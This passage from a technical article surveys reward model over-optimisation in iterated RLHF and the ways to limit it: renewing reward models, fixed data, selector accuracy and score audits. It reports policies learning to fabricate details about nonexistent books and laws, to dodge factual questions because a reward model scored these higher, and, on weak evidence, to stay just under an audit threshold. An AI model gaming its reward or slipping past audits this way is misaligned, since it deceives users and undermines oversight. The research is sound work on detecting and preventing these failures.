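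These approaches work best on different problems. If GPT-4's labels favour emojis, relabelling the data is the natural remedy. If a reward model gives too much weight to a known, countable feature, giving the model two heads is worth trying. Penalties during training make most sense for faults that emerge only as the policy changes. Baldo and colleagues' results suggest that some faults will emerge even after a repair.

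A developer who builds a fixed dataset has no training run to monitor, but can look for the same faults by comparing the chosen responses with the other candidates for each prompt. This shows which features tend to get higher scores.

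## What happens when the loop is repeated

Developers who train a policy on selected responses usually repeat the process with the improved policy. Over several rounds, the reward model becomes less reliable, because the policy starts to write responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Small differences in scores also compound, until a style that scored only slightly higher displaces the others.

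### Renewing the reward model

For Llama 2, Meta collected human comparisons in weekly batches and had annotators compare responses from the latest versions of the model, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the policy's responses change. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) traces the practice to Anthropic, which adopted it in 2022 because its reward models had seen too few high-scoring responses.

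Scoring fresh responses with an old reward model doesn't have the same effect. In one of Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments, a fixed 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge compared new stories at every step. The policy's gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points, then fell to 501 by step 460.

Wolf and colleagues tested renewal over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and, in most runs, 70-million-parameter reward models. In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model stood in for the human judge. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it with PPO. The table shows what they varied between rounds.

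| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | All so far; a fixed-size sample from every round; the latest only | Using all of them worked best |
| Reward used to train the policy | The latest reward model; the mean or lowest score of all of them; one model with their averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters; combining scores helped more at 160 million |
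| Starting policy | The SFT model; the previous round's policy; a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights | The SFT model was the most reliable |

After one round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the SFT model. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the SFT model no longer showed this collapse, even when the reward model was trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round. The benefit therefore came at least partly from newer responses, not just more data.

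Updating the reward model did not fix a policy that had already over-optimised. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy's responses had become so uniform that there was little variation for further training to use. A developer can avoid this by generating data with the latest policy but training the original SFT model on it, much as NVIDIA trained a fresh base checkpoint in each iteration of Nemotron-4. However, restarting loses some progress, which limits how far the policy can improve.

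Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Since the models were tiny and a neural network produced the labels, the ranking of the options is more useful than the number of rounds.

### How a half-point preference takes over

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a loop in which a model trains only on selections from its own output. In each round, the model produces K candidates, a curator picks one with probability proportional to exp(score), and the model learns to reproduce the picks. As K grows, the update approaches

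new probability = old probability × exp(score) / average of exp(score).

Suppose a policy writes in two equally good styles, half the time each, and the reward model scores one of them 0.5 points higher. Each round multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring style by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. After four rounds, the odds are exp(2), or 7.4 to 1, so 88% of responses use that style. After eight rounds, the odds are exp(4), or 55 to 1, and 98% of responses use it.

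Running the loop for t rounds gives the same policy as reinforcement learning with a KL coefficient β of 1/t. Each round therefore loosens the KL constraint a little, even if the developer never changes a setting.

The table gives the favoured style's share in three versions of the example. In the last version, half of each round's training data comes from the original even mixture.

| Rounds | Many candidates | Two candidates | Many candidates, half fixed data |
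|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 56% | 56% |
| 4 | 88% | 73% | 61% |
| 8 | 98% | 89% | 61% |

The formula assumes unlimited candidates, scores that never change and a model that reproduces its training data exactly. Having only two candidates slows the spread of the favoured style, but ordinary best-of-n can speed it up, because it never picks a lower-scoring response. If the score depended on style alone, best-of-4 would keep the other style only when all four candidates used it, so the favoured style would go from 50% to 94% in one round. Real responses also differ in quality, which slows the spread.

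Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop converges on the highest-scoring outputs the model could produce at the start. Each round raises the average of exp(score) by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so the guaranteed gain shrinks as the outputs' scores become more alike. The only variety that remains is among outputs tied for the top score, which keep their original relative proportions.

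The experiments used toy data and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One test scored each image by a classifier's confidence, whichever class it assigned. The classes still became increasingly unequal in size because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When two-thirds of the training images were real and one-third were selected, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average score still rose before levelling off.

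Fixed data therefore limits the drift, but by how much depends on its share of the training data. If that share is only a tenth in the two-style example, the favoured style settles at 88% instead of 61%. The fixed data could also be samples from the initial model, since the proof requires only that the data stay the same. However, the proven limit on drift applies only if selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, or less than a quarter with four candidates. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect a CIFAR-10 loop from deliberately manipulated selection.

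In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found small preferences growing in a similar way in language models, which neither study's CIFAR-10 results involve. This growth happened within single runs of reinforcement learning. They trained policies with two equally accurate reward models (79.8%), one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. On responses from the initial policies, the Qwen-based reward model scored invented details about half a standard deviation or more above honest uncertainty.

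After 600 steps, the policies trained with the Qwen-based model made up details about nonexistent books, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% for the two starting policies. Policies trained with the Llama-based model often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one, and left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. Both reward models gave about the same score whether or not a response followed a user's wrong suggestion, and the policies followed such suggestions about as often as before. This fits the formula, in which equal scores leave proportions unchanged.

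### How accurate the selector must be

Skipping selection is also risky, because training on generated data can lead to model collapse, a decline in performance. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) studies how well a selector must work to prevent it.

Their theory covers questions with two possible answers. Suppose the generator is wrong with probability p, and the selector keeps correct answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones in the kept data if (1 − p)φ > pψ, which rearranges to

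p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

The right-hand side is the breakdown point. With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the kept answers becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below this point and perfectly wrong if the rate is above it.

Without selection, correct and wrong answers are kept at the same rate (φ = ψ), so the breakdown point is 50%. A selector that keeps 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones raises it to 67%. If the generator is wrong 90% of the time, the selector must be more than nine times as likely to keep a correct answer as a wrong one for the error rate to stay below the breakdown point.

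Feng and colleagues also trained a transformer to compute eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. It got 20.2% of problems right to within 1%. When the researchers drew 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the model's probabilities were a poor guide to which one, since the candidate it rated most probable was right only 19.2% of the time.

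They then trained new transformers on the first one's answers. Without selection, even a model trained on 10 million examples was worse than the generator. Perfect selection nearly doubled the accuracy. The new model matched its generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65, which corresponds to a selector that keeps every correct answer and about 54% of the wrong ones. Only about a third of the answers kept this way are correct, so even a poor selector was enough to prevent collapse on this task.

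Selecting summaries of news articles gave less predictable results. A Llama 2 model wrote the summaries, and the researchers kept the ones to which a selecting model assigned the highest probability. Llama 3 summarised better than Llama 2, but its selections were about as useful as random ones. Training on Llama 2's own selections produced a better model than the one that wrote the summaries. Selecting by ROUGE overlap with a human-written summary worked best, but the final test also used ROUGE, which favoured that method.

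These results are compatible with the loss of variety that Ferbach and colleagues describe, because Feng and colleagues retrained only once and measured accuracy and ROUGE, neither of which would show that the outputs had become more alike. A narrower range of outputs does no harm on eigenvalue problems, which have one right answer, but for stories or personal advice it can remove good alternatives while the average score improves.

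### Reward models that label their own training data

Updating a reward model with human comparisons is slow, so developers may use an existing reward model to label the new pairs. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) trained a base reward model on half of a preference dataset. They then used the policy to generate 64 responses to each of many further prompts, and paired the responses that the base model ranked best and worst. Finally, they trained a new reward model on equal amounts of the original data and these pairs.

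This raised accuracy on held-out human preferences by up to about 2.3%, a gain similar to or greater than that from adding the other half of the human data. Part of the advantage probably arose because the new pairs came from the policy itself, while the human comparisons covered whatever responses the datasets contained. Gains were larger with better base models.

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates makes the labels more reliable. Pace and colleagues prove that if the base model's preference probabilities are always within ε of the true ones, the label is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε as the number of candidates grows, or at least 80% when ε = 0.1. But the error has to stay within ε for every pair, including those with extreme scores, and over-optimisation experiments show that reward models are often inaccurate at those scores.

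Pairing the best and worst responses can also strengthen a bias. The reward model in the earlier example adds half a point for each standard deviation of extra length. Given a random pair, it picks the better response 85% of the time and the longer one 65% of the time. Given the best and worst of 64, it picks the better response almost every time, but it also picks the longer one in about 95% of pairs. The new reward model's training labels would be accurate, but they would also make length look like a very good predictor of quality.

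### Auditing a sample of the scores

A developer can also correct the policy's reward during training without replacing the reward model. Wang and colleagues audited some of the responses in each run. An audited response received a gold reward instead of its usual score, minus a fine if the usual score was too high:

audited reward = gold reward − F × excess,

where the excess is the amount by which the gap between the usual score and the gold reward exceeds a set tolerance. Suppose the usual score is 2.0, the gold reward is 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.5. The excess is 1 point, so the audited reward is −4.5 if F is 5 and −49.5 if F is 50.

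The table shows how often two judges from an unrelated model family preferred the final policy's responses to those of the SFT model.

| Responses audited | F | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2%, at random | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5%, at random | 0 | 68.0% |
| 5%, at random | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20%, at random | 5 | 71.4% |
| 8.2%, targeted | 20 | 73.1% |

Random audits with fines worked better when they were frequent and mild than when they were rare and severe, even though the expected fine was the same. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to unstable training, since a few very large fines can dominate an update. A length penalty (60.4% win rate) and an ensemble of two reward models from different families (61.4%) both did worse than no audit.

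Targeted audits checked responses that the reward model scored much higher than a second reward model did. The researchers set the threshold to catch 5% of responses, but the share caught grew to 8.2% as the policy changed. Each targeted audit helped about as much as a random one. There was also weak evidence that the policy learned to stay just below the threshold.

The auditor was a pair of Skywork reward models. Each run produced about 307,000 responses, so a 5% audit meant scoring roughly 15,000 of them during training, on a scale comparable to the reward model's. A developer would more plausibly use a strong automatic judge for this than human raters, and have people check the judge.

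Even a strong judge can share the policy's faults. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) uses a language model to propose and test biases, and recommends routine audits of this kind when developers build reward models. It found that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model often favoured responses with hallucinated content. Both of Wang and colleagues' gold models belong to that series, so their audits may have missed some fabrication. The reward model also stayed the same throughout each run, and the study doesn't show whether audits would keep it useful over several rounds.

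### Where fresh human judgement is needed

The best-supported approach is to collect new comparisons of the latest policy's responses and add them to the old ones before retraining the reward model. More comparisons also help within a round. In Wang and colleagues' best-of-64 tests, 42% of the score gain was not reflected in the gold reward when the reward model was trained on 5,000 pairs, compared with 17% for 80,000 pairs. Reward models labeled these pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how many human comparisons a developer would need.

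These experiments also don't establish how often people should provide them. Meta used weekly batches but did not test that interval, and Wolf and colleagues renewed the reward model after each round of 6,000 PPO steps without trying other schedules. The need probably depends more on how far the policy has moved than on elapsed time. In their forecasting study, Wang and colleagues recalculated the effect of an edit at later checkpoints and found that the policy's incentive to produce a feature had sometimes grown or reversed.

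A developer can check the reward model's accuracy on the new policy's responses after every round and collect a full batch of comparisons when it falls. This accuracy doesn't measure variety, so people should also keep reading responses side by side to notice if they become too similar.

If a reward model's training data keeps a core of human-labelled pairs, the model can label many of the rest. Pace and colleagues kept such a core in their experiments with human data, as did the developers of Skywork-Reward-V2. Neither result shows for how many rounds a reward model could keep labelling its own training data without new human judgements.
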